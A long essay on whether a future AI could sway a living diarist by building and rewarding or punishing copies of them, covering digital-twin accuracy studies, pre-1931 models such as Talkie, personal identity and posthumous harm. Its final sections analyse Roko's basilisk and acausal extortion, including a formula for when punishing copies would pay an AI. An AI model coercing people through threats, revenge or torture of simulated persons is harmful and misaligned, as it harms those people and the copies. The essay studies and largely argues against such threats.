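The Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used these repeated answers to find that 61% of the variation in people's differences from the average was stable and 39% was noise, which no twin could predict. Only 6 percentage points of the stable part came from a general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people. The remaining 55 were specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but can't stand cilantro. The language model captured about a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58%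 of it.

The twins did much better on questions close to what their information covered. On ten questions about government policies, the question-specific differences they captured accounted for 13.4% of the variation between people, compared with 0.4% on 29 questions on other topics. This may explain why Park and colleagues had more success, since their participants had spent two hours talking about their families, work and society, and the survey then asked about politics, religion and family. An AI that had read the diarist's messages about politics might predict the diarist's vote but not how the diarist felt about strangers reading the diaries.

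It's hard to say whether the records lacked the information or the model failed to use it. Ahn and colleagues tried a simple statistical method on the same records, training it on other participants' answers to each question. It explained 9% of the variation in the mega-study, twice as much as the best twins, so the records held more information than GPT-4.1 extracted. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the twins weren't given anyone's answers to the new questions. Peng and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical method and couldn't get the correlation above 0.29, even with 650 people to learn from. They doubt that anyone will get much beyond 0.3 with this kind of data.

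The twins' answers initially had only 63% of the spread found among real people. Training the model further on participants' earlier answers raised this to 93%, but made the twins worse at predicting the individuals they were modeled on. A simulated town could similarly contain the right mixture of generous, anxious and stubborn people but assign those traits to the wrong individuals.

### Newer models

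Newer models have not clearly solved this problem, although AI has improved a great deal since GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025. On the mega-study's questions, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several others explained between 2.2% and 3.4% of people's differences from the average, while GPT-4.1 at its best setting explained 4.4%. All of these models are older than Claude Opus 5.5, which Park and colleagues used for their latest results. Those results are not directly comparable with the mega-study's because the questions were different.

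Zhang and Ma (2026) published a similar test in January in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* and later added newer models. Average accuracy over 17 tasks ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, depending on the model. Correlations on single questions were mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than those from random answers.

Zhang and Ma also checked whether the twins made human mistakes. In the sample of real people, 16 well-known effects appeared, most of them errors of judgment. The worst model reproduced five and the best, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced eleven. In one task, people estimate the number of countries in Africa after seeing an irrelevant number, which pulls their guesses towards it. Three of the models nearly always gave the correct answer, 54. In another task, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk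 of its own, but in all five models with reported figures, fewer than 10% of the twins refused. A copy that reasoned better than the diarist might well make a different choice about the diaries.

A diarist leaves mostly prose, and *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) tests a situation closer to that. It compares models that fill in personality questionnaires on behalf of the people who wrote various texts. In many cases the answers stayed close to the average person's scores, even when the average error was low. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

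A further difficulty is that copies of past people have to think as people did at the time. Zhang and Ma used answers that people gave at different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, and told the models the date and what was happening. For three models, this information changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The models usually recognised the date, but it had little effect on their answers.

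### Models that stop at a date

Training a model only on text from before a certain date is a more thorough way to keep out later knowledge. In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford announced the largest such model they knew of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained it on 260 billion tokens from English-language books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law from before 1931. They chose that date because American copyright has expired on works published before then.

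Some facts from after the cutoff date still got into the training data. A smaller early version could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president from 1933, and the 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This can happen because libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old ones. Luo and colleagues, who built the model that stops at 1913, also had to remove library ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from their texts.

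The problem is hard to eliminate even when developers look for it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a set of Polish models that stop at 1918, estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of their text is known to be contaminated. The same share of Talkie's text would be between 100 million and a billion tokens. A single leaked sentence about the burned diaries could reveal the diarist's choice to a copy of the diarist.

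Transcription errors are another problem. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software has to convert photographs of pages into text, and the result is often partly gibberish. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI systems transcribe more accurately but sometimes insert modern facts into the old text.

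Talkie's training also involved modern models. A model trained only on old books continues whatever text it receives and doesn't hold a conversation. To teach Talkie to converse, the developers first trained it on etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, which they could turn into questions and answers because of their regular layout. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate Talkie's replies, and trained it to produce more replies like those that scored well. Finally, they trained it on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that using modern models makes Talkie's behaviour less true to the period. After this training, the early version answered in bulleted lists, like a web page. In future, they hope to rate the replies with models trained on text from the same period as Talkie's.

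The developers planned to release a larger model, about as capable as GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, and thought they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text. Underwood and colleagues were still testing the 13-billion-parameter versions of Talkie when they published their comparison of models in September.

Their results depend on the task. They first gave models a real passage from the period along with several false ones, and checked which passage each model assigned the highest probability. Talkie did best. On questions that call for a short piece of period writing, it assigned the real passage the highest probability 25% of the time, compared with 9% for a modern model more than five times its size. They then had the models write their own answers. On a scale where real passages average 90, GPT-6 Astra scored 71 and the conversational version of Talkie scored 33.

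The best imitation of the past currently comes from a model that was also trained on later writing, but it still exaggerates period traits. Characters in its nineteenth-century dialogue wrongly say "thee" and "thou", and the women may be far too pious. Modern reasoning models can often recognise these faults. When they have to choose between their own weaker answers and the real ones, they pick the real one 71% to 84% of the time. Underwood and colleagues therefore expect the writing to improve.

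### Published writing and the people behind it

In July, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), doctoral students in history and computer science, criticised Talkie in *The Archive is Not a Toy*. Chloë Farr had met two of the developers five months before the release and asked what they would include, what they would leave out and how they would acknowledge the gaps. According to the article, the developers showed only vague interest.

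Polay and colleagues object mainly to the narrow range of people whose writing went into Talkie. Publishers in 1930 mostly printed white, male and well-off authors, libraries have digitised only some of what they printed, and Talkie's sources include hardly anything handwritten or in other languages. The developers haven't released the list of texts. Their website presents Talkie as a language model "from 1930", so a casual user may take its answers for what people in general believed then. In one of the article's examples, Talkie generated the answer that it would not let a black professor teach its child. The developers later added a filter that hides such answers behind a warning that they may be inappropriate. Polay and colleagues would prefer a warning that the answers give a narrow and incomplete view of the past.

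This seems right, and better than removing the prejudice. Many people in 1930 did hold such views, and a model that never expressed them would be a worse guide to the period. But many others didn't, including the black professors. The developers had said in their announcement that Talkie reflects the values of its sources and that they want to add other languages. Adding languages would help a little, but no choice of published sources would include what most people thought and never wrote down. Underwood and colleagues say much the same about their own test, and note that checking a model against a random sample of people from the streets of 1850 would be very difficult.

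Even a model trained on a perfectly balanced collection of texts would not reproduce an individual. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen describes talking to such a model as talking to a "simulated collectivity". Suppose that 60% of what people wrote about Prohibition in 1930 supported it and 40% opposed it. If a model reproduced these proportions exactly, its answers would favour Prohibition in about six conversations out of ten and oppose it in the rest, whereas few people in 1930 would have changed their minds from one conversation to the next. If the model were told to answer as a brewer from Milwaukee, its answers would probably oppose Prohibition every time, but they would then represent Milwaukee brewers in general, some of whom may have supported it.

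Training a model on one person's writing alone would not solve this problem either. A diary of a million words comes to about 1.3 million tokens, and training Talkie took 200,000 times as many. A model of the diarist would have to learn English and most of its knowledge of the world from other people's writing, and only the rest from the diary. Digital twins already work this way, and those in the mega-study mostly gave the answers other people would have given.

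### Emulating a brain

None of these systems reproduces the workings of anyone's brain, which is what an emulation would have to do. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the most detailed work is on much smaller brains. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built a computer model of an adult fruit fly's brain from a map of its wiring, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. The model treats every neuron as the same simple unit, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough, and it leaves out many of the chemical signals that change how real neurons behave. A human brain has nearly 700,000 times as many neurons. The wiring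 came from a single fly that died long before anyone built the model, so the researchers had to test its predictions on other flies.

### Testing a copy of someone who has died

Peng and colleagues could find out how poor their digital twins were because they could ask the original people new questions. Nobody can do this with the dead, so the only way to test a copy of a dead person is to withhold part of the person's record while building the copy, then compare the copy with that part. *InterviewSim* (2026) does this with public figures, using some of their published interviews to build the simulation and others to test it. The same method would work for a politician who died in 1990.

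However, the hidden part is the same kind of evidence as the rest. People tell interviewers the same stories for decades, so a copy that had learned those stories would do well in the test even if it knew nothing about what the politician said at home. Even a sealed diary could test the copy only on things somebody wrote down. The AI has to guess most about everything else, and there is no record to check those guesses against.

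The AI may also have seen the answers. Underwood and colleagues avoided famous authors for this reason. They blanked out obscure names in 16 of their books and asked four modern models to fill them in, and the models failed all 240 times. This is reassuring about little-known books, but the people a future AI could reconstruct best will often be those others have written about most. The evidence withheld for testing is also limited. Once the builders have used a sealed diary to correct a copy of a dead person, they need another diary to test whether the correction worked, and that person can't write one.

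The mega-study's scores also depend on two things that the dead can't supply. The first is the average answer of their contemporaries, which a tester needs to tell whether a copy has captured a person or only the period. Surveys will provide some of these averages for a diarist in 2026, but regular opinion polls began only in the 1930s, too late for someone who wrote letters in 1920. The second is a repeat answer from the same person, which shows how consistent that person was.

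The diarist's decision to burn the diaries matters most in this case, but it gives only one result to compare with a copy's choice. If a copy with no information about that decision also burned the diaries, it would have made one correct prediction, which a coin toss would have had an even chance of making.

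## Whether a copy's fate concerns the original

Even a copy that passed every test of accuracy would not let a later AI influence the diarist's choices unless the diarist cared what happened to the copy. Someone who suspects they are the copy has a selfish reason to care, but someone who is sure of being the original needs a different reason.

The strength of that reason affects the earlier sums. Let *k* be the diarist's concern for the copy as a fraction of their concern for themselves. As before, privacy is worth 15, the copy's life is worth 1,000 or −1,000, and there is a 1% chance, whatever the diarist does, that an AI builds the copy and follows its rule. Publishing is then worth 10*k* and burning is worth 15 − 10*k*, so the diarist should publish only if *k* is above 75%. If the AI were certain to build the copy, *k* would only need to be above 0.75%.

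If the copy is the same person as the diarist, *k* should be 1. If the copy is somebody new, *k* is however much the diarist cares about strangers. On a third view, it doesn't matter much whether the copy is the same person, and *k* can fall anywhere between those two values.

### The copy as the same person

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines travelling to Mars by teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the exact state of every cell in the traveller's body, destroys the body and sends the information by radio. A machine on Mars then builds an identical body out of new matter. The person who wakes up there remembers pressing the button on Earth and still has a cut from that morning's shave. Some people regard this as a fast way to travel, because they think a person is a pattern and continues to exist wherever that pattern is rebuilt.

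*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) gives an argument for this view. Suppose somebody replaces 1% of a person's brain each month for 100 months with circuits that do the same job. The person stays conscious and notices no change. It is hard to believe that any one replacement kills them, so the fully electronic person at the end seems to be the same person. If people can survive replacement over years, they should survive it over hours or minutes, and perhaps all at once. Opponents can reply that the intermediate stages matter. A ship stays the same ship if its crew replaces one plank at a time, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Chalmers leans towards thinking people would survive instant replacement, though he would hesitate before trying it.

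An AI working only from records has no brain to replace or scan. Chalmers asks whether an Einstein rebuilt from records would be Einstein himself, waking as if from a long coma, or at best something like a copy. He expects people to answer much as they do about uploading in general, which philosophers disagree about. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a teletransported person survives, and 31% that the person dies.

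Asking a copy whether it is the original person would not settle the question. One respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would, by definition, still express enthusiasm. If the original was a sceptic, a faithful emulation would presumably deny being the same person.

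### The copy as someone new

Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. If someone paints one red, it looks different but is still the same ball. What Parfit calls the standard view is that it is the same ball because it has followed a continuous path through space and time, and its existence at each point is partly due to its existence just before.

Applied to people, this idea leads to the view that someone continues to exist only if enough of their brain does. People who accept this view think the teletransporter kills its passengers. Similarly, Parfit mentions Christians who insist on burial because they believe that if their bodies were burned and the ashes scattered, even God could make only a replica.

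*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) proposes a looser requirement, a chain of states in which changing one would change the next. Replacing parts or pausing need not break the chain, so a brain frozen in 2060 and revived in 2100 might qualify. A diary differs from a paused brain, however, because no state of the diarist's mind produces another during the decades between the writing and the copy. The diarist's thoughts affect the copy only through what they wrote. A copy built from papers would therefore seem to be a new person.

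Pomona College's course notes *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) describe a test from the philosopher Bernard Williams that uses fear. Someone tells you that they will torture you, but will first replace your memories and character with another person's. Williams thinks you would still expect to feel the pain, which suggests that you stay with your body. By this test, the diarist has nothing to fear from what an AI does to hardware in 2100. But the notes add that the answer changes when the story includes the other person, who receives your memories and escapes the torture. You may then feel that you have moved to the other body. Fear is a poor guide here because telling the story differently can reverse the answer.

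### Two copies at once

In a 1957 passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Guy Incognito* (2011), Williams imagined a man called Charles who seems to remember the life of Guy Fawkes. All the memories that historians can check fit the historical record. The rest are plausible and even explain facts that had puzzled historians. Charles is in much the same position as a copy that an AI has fitted to the record.

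But if this could happen to Charles, it could happen to his brother Robert at the same time. They can't both be Fawkes, because they are two people, and neither has a better claim. Williams concluded that neither is Fawkes, and that Charles wouldn't be Fawkes even if Robert's memories had stayed normal. As *The Possibility of Reincarnation* explains, what happens to Robert doesn't affect how Charles is related to Fawkes.

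An AI could run two copies of the diarist, rewarding one and tormenting the other. If both were the diarist, they would be the same person, who would be happy and miserable at once. Some philosophers reply that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. A single copy could then be the diarist. But if two copies were equally close, and this meant that neither was the diarist, the AI could end the diarist's survival by starting a second copy in another building. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on something so external.

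People who hope to be uploaded disagree about this too. According to the biostasis survey, some believe that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person and that deleting one is therefore a death. Others think identity consists mainly of memories, and that deleting a branch may be permissible if the memories persist elsewhere.

Duplication is also a problem for the view that a person is a body. Pomona College's *Physical and psychological fission* (1999) considers what would happen if someone split a body into two halves that both continued to function. Parfit's statement of the physical view requires that the continuity doesn't branch, so that two people can't both count as the original. The case of two copies therefore shows only that one original can't be identical to both, not that people are bodies.

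### Caring without identity

In another of Parfit's stories, the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He talks to his replica on Mars over a video link, and the replica promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book. They are clearly two people, since pinching one doesn't hurt the other. Parfit denies that the man on Earth faces something almost as bad as ordinary death, though most of us would think he does. He thinks being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, because psychological connection is what matters and the replica has it. Someone whose brain divides in two would have that connection to both resulting people without being identical to either.

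On this view, a diarist has reason to care about both of the AI's copies. The connection is limited, though, because a copy that resumes at the fireplace shares the diarist's life only up to that evening, not the decades the original lives afterward.

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that the pattern view is hard to combine with ordinary self-interest. People who hope to survive as uploads need a person to be only a pattern, since otherwise the upload might be someone else. They also want to survive for their own sake, but if Parfit is right, survival matters in that way only if identity is something beyond the pattern. The same difficulty applies to the threat. A diarist who accepts that the copy is "me" because a person is only a pattern may lose the usual reason to dread what happens to "me". If replication is about as good as ordinary survival, that could be a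 reason to care more about replicas or less about one's own future.

### Missing and invented memories

If a copy matches 90% of the diarist's memories, whether its fate concerns the diarist depends largely on which memories match. Parfit distinguishes memories of experiences from memories of facts and skills, which most people with amnesia keep. A copy might reach 90% with things that many other people also know, and get all the diarist's private memories wrong.

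If the copy instead has nine-tenths of the diarist's memories of their own life, it probably has more of them than the diarist will have in old age. Nobody thinks ordinary forgetting kills people. Psychological theories of identity allow for forgetting by linking earlier and later selves through a chain of connections. In a handout, the philosopher Ted Sider defines two people as psychologically continuous if a series of direct connections, through memory or character, joins them.

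Suppose the AI copies the diarist, then copies the copy, and so on, with each copy keeping 90% of the previous one's memories. The third copy keeps 73% of the diarist's memories, the tenth 35% and the fiftieth about 0.5%, yet all are continuous with the diarist. If the diarist's concern for each copy matched the share of memories it kept, that concern would fall below the 75% threshold at the third copy. Someone who thinks identity is all or nothing has to accept that even the fiftieth copy is the diarist, or pick a generation at which the diarist disappears. The gradual view seems more reasonable here, although a percentage is a crude measure, because losing every memory of one's daughter is worse than losing the memories of a thousand train journeys.

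If the AI tosses a coin to settle each fact about the diarist's past that left no trace, one copy might get them all right by chance. If only the pattern matters, that copy is closer to the diarist than the others, though nobody can tell which copy it is. But on the theory in Sider's handout, an apparent memory connects two people only if the earlier event caused it in the appropriate way. The coin tosses caused the copy's memories of the guessed facts, so those memories don't connect it to the diarist.

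The causal requirement also raises doubts about memories that the AI rebuilds from evidence. If the diarist wrote about a walk by the sea, the walk helped cause the copy's memory of it, through the diary and the AI, but it isn't obvious that this is the right kind of cause. People who picture a childhood holiday only because their mother described it in a letter don't usually count as remembering it.

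### The missing grandfather

In an online discussion of ancestor simulations, one participant hopes to bring back a grandfather they never met. Many possible minds would fit what the family knows about him. The participant thinks each of these minds would fully be the grandfather, both to itself and to them, because there is no objective standard of identity.

A critic objects that unless the simulation starts from people's actual brain states, the simulated people won't behave as the real ones did. For example, the critic nearly always eats breakfast alone, so other people's memories couldn't show what the critic will eat tomorrow. Small differences like this would grow, and a few generations later the simulation would contain none of the people born in reality. The participant accepts this but doesn't mind, as long as the simulation produces versions of the people they like.

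The participant's standard has the same problem as in the case of Charles and Robert. If a thousand different minds fit the family's memories, they can't all be one man. Any of them might satisfy the grandchild, but that wouldn't make it the original man. But the critic's standard is too strict, because a man who has eggs instead of toast is still the same man.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI personality clones, suggests a better target, which it calls climate fidelity. A clone should match the range of responses a person might give, much as a climate model can get a region's typical weather right without predicting next Tuesday's. By this standard, it doesn't matter if a clone picks the wrong breakfast. But a gentle copy of a man who was cruel in private would be a failure, even if his family never saw the cruelty. The paper also conjectures, though this is untested, that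 the fact that things have been at stake for people is harder to clone than what they know or how they sound.

Amy Kurzweil never met her grandfather Fredric, a conductor who died in 1970, but she has talked to a chatbot that answers questions with sentences he wrote. *Chatbots of the dead*, by Kurzweil and Story, describes how her father, Ray, stored Fredric's papers and later digitised them with her for the chatbot. Ray said it felt "like talking to him". Kurzweil and Story compare such a chatbot to an actor playing a part, and say that however accurate a representation is, it remains a representation. This is surely right about a program that selects sentences from a file. But a conscious copy would be more than a representation, because it would be a person in its own right, whether or not that person was Fredric.

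### Wishes about what happens after death

An AI's actions in 2100 might matter to the diarist's life even if the copy is a different person. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2026) explains the standard argument that events after death can harm people, which the philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg both defended in 1984. A man called Zed wants to be cremated, but someone buries him after he dies. The burial frustrates his desire, and on their account having a frustrated desire is bad for a person. The harm is to the living Zed, who had the desire, and not to his corpse.

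This kind of harm doesn't require any change in the victim. In an example from Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead*, your daughter dies in India and you don't know. You have suffered a misfortune, though your mind and body are unchanged.

The philosopher Ernest Partridge objected that nothing can alter a moment of someone's life after they have died. Defenders of the idea that burying Zed hurts him while he is alive agree that later events have no effects on earlier ones. Heathwood illustrates their point with Mia, who smokes a cigarette and announces that it is her last. If she smokes another in five years, her announcement will turn out to have been false, but the taste of today's cigarette won't change.

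Suppose, similarly, that the diarist wants never to be rebuilt, but the AI of 2100 rebuilds them anyway. Then the diarist had a wish in 2026 that was going to fail. The AI could have fulfilled that wish by not rebuilding them, but it could not have changed anything the diarist felt or did, including their decision about the diaries. So even if posthumous harm is real, it gives the AI no influence over the diarist's choice.

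Not every frustrated wish seems to be a harm. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting them to recover. The stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. The recovery doesn't plausibly make Parfit's life better, so he suggests counting only desires about one's own life. The diarist's wish that nobody rebuild them would count. A wish for the copy to be happy would count only if the copy's life was in some sense the diarist's own, which again depends on who the copy is.

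The philosopher Richard Brandt raised a problem about desires that disappear. Suppose his six-year-old son wants to ride a roller coaster when he turns fifty. If the son no longer wants to at fifty, skipping the ride seems harmless. The dead no longer want anything either, so ignoring their past desires may seem harmless too. One reply is that people want many things only on condition that they still want them later. Someone who wants to go for a walk later usually means only if they still feel like it, but nobody who wants to be cremated means only if they still want it once they are dead. Heathwood isn't fully convinced, because even if the boy had insisted on the ride whether or not he changed his mind, it would be odd to say that missing it harmed him at fifty.

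There are also more general doubts about whether events after death can harm a person. If only pleasure and pain can make a life better or worse, nothing after death can do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports David Velleman's objection that we think of someone's current well-being as a fact about the present, not about how the present relates to their future. Heathwood concludes that it is hard to know whether posthumous harm is real.

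### What the copy is owed

A conscious copy can suffer whether or not its suffering concerns anyone else. Chalmers says that an upload whose original is still alive presumably has some rights, though perhaps not to the original's possessions or friends. The AI's punishment of the copy would be hard to justify under any account of identity. The AI would be tormenting either the diarist, for burning their own papers, or a new person, for something somebody else did before that person existed. *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) suggests that, on Parfit's view, moral responsibility could extend to someone with enough psychological continuity with the person who acted. But even a copy that inherited responsibility for the fire would not deserve a miserable life for it.

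The proposal to right past wrongs would create copies of people who suffered or died young, so that the copies could have the good lives the originals missed. In the discussion under it, one critic imagines that someone tortures you for the rest of your life while a perfect clone of you enjoys pleasure equal to your suffering. The critic doubts that the clone's pleasure would compensate you. The author replies that the victims' suffering has already happened, and that it would still be better for a close version of the victim to fulfil the victim's hopes.

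The critic accepts that a dead person's wishes can come true, as when someone dies for a cause that later succeeds, but doesn't see what a copy adds. The author answers that many people have wishes about their own lives, such as being happy and having a loving family. The critic asks whether you would be satisfied to hear that a clone was living the life you wanted while you weren't. The author would feel happier about an exact copy's good life than about a friend's or a stranger's, but the critic would find no comfort in it.

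Their disagreement may partly reflect what each of them wants. If the copy is another person, its happy family life doesn't fulfil someone's wish to have such a life themselves, but it does fulfil the wish of someone who would have been glad for any sufficiently similar person to have one. So giving a copy a happy life might make amends to one victim but not to another with the same history.

Turchin goes further in *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty* (s-risks are risks of suffering on a vast scale). He proposes that for each moment of suffering, a benevolent AI would simulate 1,000 lives that include the same moment and continue happily. Someone in pain couldn't tell whether they were the original or one of the thousand, so they could expect relief next. He hopes this could undo even the suffering of dinosaurs, though he recognises that the amount of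 computing needed would be a problem. But the original would still have gone through whatever came next, and the AI would first have to put a thousand more people in pain.

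## Whether a future AI would carry out a threat or promise

Suppose the diarist does care about the copy, and hears that a future AI will punish the copies of people who burned their diaries. The diarist still has to ask whether the AI would follow through, which means carrying out a threat or promise after the other person has already chosen. An AI that punished the copy in 2100 would be acting 74 years after the diarist's choice.

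The best-known argument that an AI would follow through is Roko's basilisk. In the 2010 post that Yudkowsky deleted, Roko Mijic had in mind a benevolent AI that does what humanity would want on reflection. Such an AI could save many lives, so every day's delay in building it means deaths that it could have prevented. Mijic worried that it might therefore punish people who knew about the risks to humanity's survival but gave less than all their spare income to reducing them. Later versions drop the benevolence and apply to almost any AI that benefits from existing. The general argument has five premises and a conclusion:

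1. A powerful AI will probably exist one day, and it will be able to make conscious copies of people who lived before it.
2. The AI would gain if people had built it sooner.
3. Some people alive now know that such an AI could exist, and could speed up its arrival.
4. Those people would help if they expected the AI to punish the copies of anyone who knew and didn't help.
5. The AI would therefore adopt a policy of punishing those copies, and would keep to it.
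6. So people who work this out in advance have a reason to help.

The diarist's case has the same form, except that the AI wants the diaries instead of an earlier start.

### Whether an earlier start would help the AI

A benevolent AI would save more lives if it existed sooner, but it would also object to torturing people. Yudkowsky later put the probability that a benevolent AI would torture people at about zero, according to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on a wiki hostile to LessWrong. He added that if he expected a design to behave that way, he would build a different AI.

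His second remark applies to other AIs too. The people under threat include those who decide what to build, and if none of them builds an AI that punishes, they are all safe. Each has a reason to help build one only if the others will do so anyway. A participant in one online discussion points out that they would first have to agree to build the punishing kind, which would be a strange choice. This argument is less reassuring if builders can't control how their AI turns out.

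It also isn't clear that help would bring the same AI into existence sooner. A project that finished ten years earlier, with other engineers and methods, might produce an AI with different goals. The AI of 2100 would then gain nothing from the extra help, and might never exist.

### An AI that considers only effects

For an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT), punishing a copy uses computing power and doesn't change when people built the AI. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk.

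Punishing past conduct can discourage other people from repeating it, which is partly why courts jail thieves. An AI might punish copies of past people to frighten people who are alive in 2100. But that would be an ordinary threat to people who can see what the AI does, and a convincing film of the punishment would frighten them just as much. An AI might also attack living opponents because they could still switch it off, but that reason doesn't apply to the copy of a dead diarist.

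An AI might also want revenge. If it valued the suffering of people who hadn't helped, CDT would recommend punishing them. Such an AI is possible, but the basilisk argument gives no reason to expect one, because it assumes an AI that punishes people only as a means to something else. A vengeful AI might just as well want to punish the people who built it.

### An AI that keeps to its policies

Some decision theories recommend acts that have no good effects by the time anyone performs them. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine an AI that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher has its source code and can predict perfectly what it will do. The researcher also has a computer virus that, if released, would cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus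 only if the AI is going to pay.

Under CDT, the AI pays once the virus is loose, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but would not do so if the AI were certain to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent should choose the best policy, meaning a rule that assigns an act to everything it might observe, and then follow that policy whatever it observes. Functional decision theory (FDT) uses the same idea.

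An AI that chose policies in this way might carry out threats as well as resist them. If people would have built it sooner because it was going to punish those who didn't help, it might punish them even though the punishment would no longer achieve anything.

An AI that began with CDT would not turn itself into one like this, at least where the past is concerned. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if it could rewrite itself, it would make commitments only for situations that began after the rewriting. In another version of their story, the AI gets a chance to commit itself to refusing after the researcher already has its original code. It declines, because it reasons that rewriting itself now won't affect the code the researcher is reading. If it were sure that the researcher's copy would also decline, it would even pay up to $49 million to avoid making the commitment. Similarly, an AI that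 began with CDT in 2095 might commit itself to punishing people who acted against it after that date, but it would see no point in a policy about choices people made in 2026.

In an online discussion, someone who fears the basilisk objects that a superintelligent AI might discover and adopt a different decision theory. Another participant answers that learning about a theory doesn't mean following it. But an AI could still acquire such a theory from its makers or in training.

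### Whether people's choices depend on the real policy

Even an AI that keeps to its policies would punish people only if punishing them were the better policy. Suppose 1,000 people know the AI could exist. Each person who helps gains the AI 100 units, and each copy it punishes loses it 1 unit. The table shows the AI's result under each policy.

| What people can tell about the AI's real policy | If the AI never punishes | If the AI punishes everyone who didn't help |
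|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 help: 30,000 | 300 help: 30,000 − 700 = 29,300 |
| A little | 300 help: 30,000 | 310 help: 31,000 − 690 = 30,310 |
| Almost everything | 50 help: 5,000 | 600 help: 60,000 − 400 = 59,600 |

If people cannot learn anything about the AI's policy, 300 of them help because they fear an AI they have imagined. The real AI gets the same help whether or not it punishes anyone, and it saves 700 units by not punishing anyone.

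The middle row is more worrying. Because punishment is so cheap in this example, the AI needs only seven more helpers to make it worthwhile. In general, let *g* be the value of one helper and *c* the cost of punishing one copy. Let *h*₀ be the share of people who help if the AI never punishes, and *h*₁ the share who help if it does. Punishing is the better policy when

(*h*₁ − *h*₀) × *g* > (1 − *h*₁) × *c*.

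For a superintelligent AI with a planet-sized computer, *c* might be tiny, and the AI could reduce the total further by punishing only a few people at random. The resources that punishment takes are therefore a weak objection by themselves. But if *h*₁ is no higher than *h*₀, any punishment is a waste, however small *c* is.

The two shares would differ if people could read the AI's mind in advance. Suppose Alice has the complete source code of Bob, an AI that she is certain somebody will build one day. She can see from the code that Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she hates if she doesn't. She would have chosen differently if the code had been different, so her choice depends on Bob's real policy.

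Nobody in 2026 has the source code of an AI from 2100. Yudkowsky's main reply to the basilisk is that no one on Earth, himself included, knows enough to be in Alice's position, even if they were trying to get there. The AI would prefer people to believe in the threat without its having to carry it out. To tell an AI that was bluffing from one that wasn't, people would need to understand it in great detail. Someone replying to *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question on LessWrong, likewise calls the barriers to knowing enough "severe". (Acausal extortion is a threat that works only because the victim can model the agent behind it.)

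One forum post argues that people don't need so much detail, because most of a superintelligent mind is irrelevant to its decision about whether to punish anyone, and the argument for punishment is short enough for a human to follow. A person and an AI might therefore go through the same few steps and reach the same conclusion, much as Soares thinks two players of a simple game might.

The weakness of this argument is that the AI can keep reasoning after the person stops. It can go through the frightening steps and then ask whether punishing people would have changed what they did. The post considers this possibility and replies that if the AI can discard the argument, the person was wrong to find it sound. That is true, but the critics claim the same thing.

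Human choices may also depend too little on decision theory for the link to exist. A comment under *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post for people distressed by the idea, points out that even a deep understanding of such a theory is different from making decisions by it. Some people who read about the basilisk are frightened and others laugh, probably more because of their temperament than because of anything a future AI will do.

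According to one forum user, somebody asked Soares whether the probability involved could really be below one in 10²⁴, and Soares answered, "Flatly: yes." This seems overconfident, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be higher than that. But the reasoning does support the view that an AI would leave the copies alone.

### Refusing to give in

Yudkowsky's other main reply is that people can refuse to give in to threats. An AI that knows the diarist will ignore all threats has nothing to gain by making one. In 2010 he called it obvious that one should accept mutually beneficial deals of this kind and ignore blackmail, though he admitted nobody had proved it formally. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein still had no satisfactory formal account of the reasoning this policy requires.

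A person can also refuse a threat some of the time. Suppose two people have $10 to share, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing if the other refuses. Yudkowsky, who considers $5 fair, would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The person making the threat would then get slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so the threat would gain them nothing.

Someone who chooses by policy can refuse a threat without having committed to refusing beforehand, though some people who have thought a lot about the basilisk fear that it is too late for them to commit. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an AI that chooses by policy refuses to pay even after it sees the virus, because refusing is the best policy for an agent in that situation.

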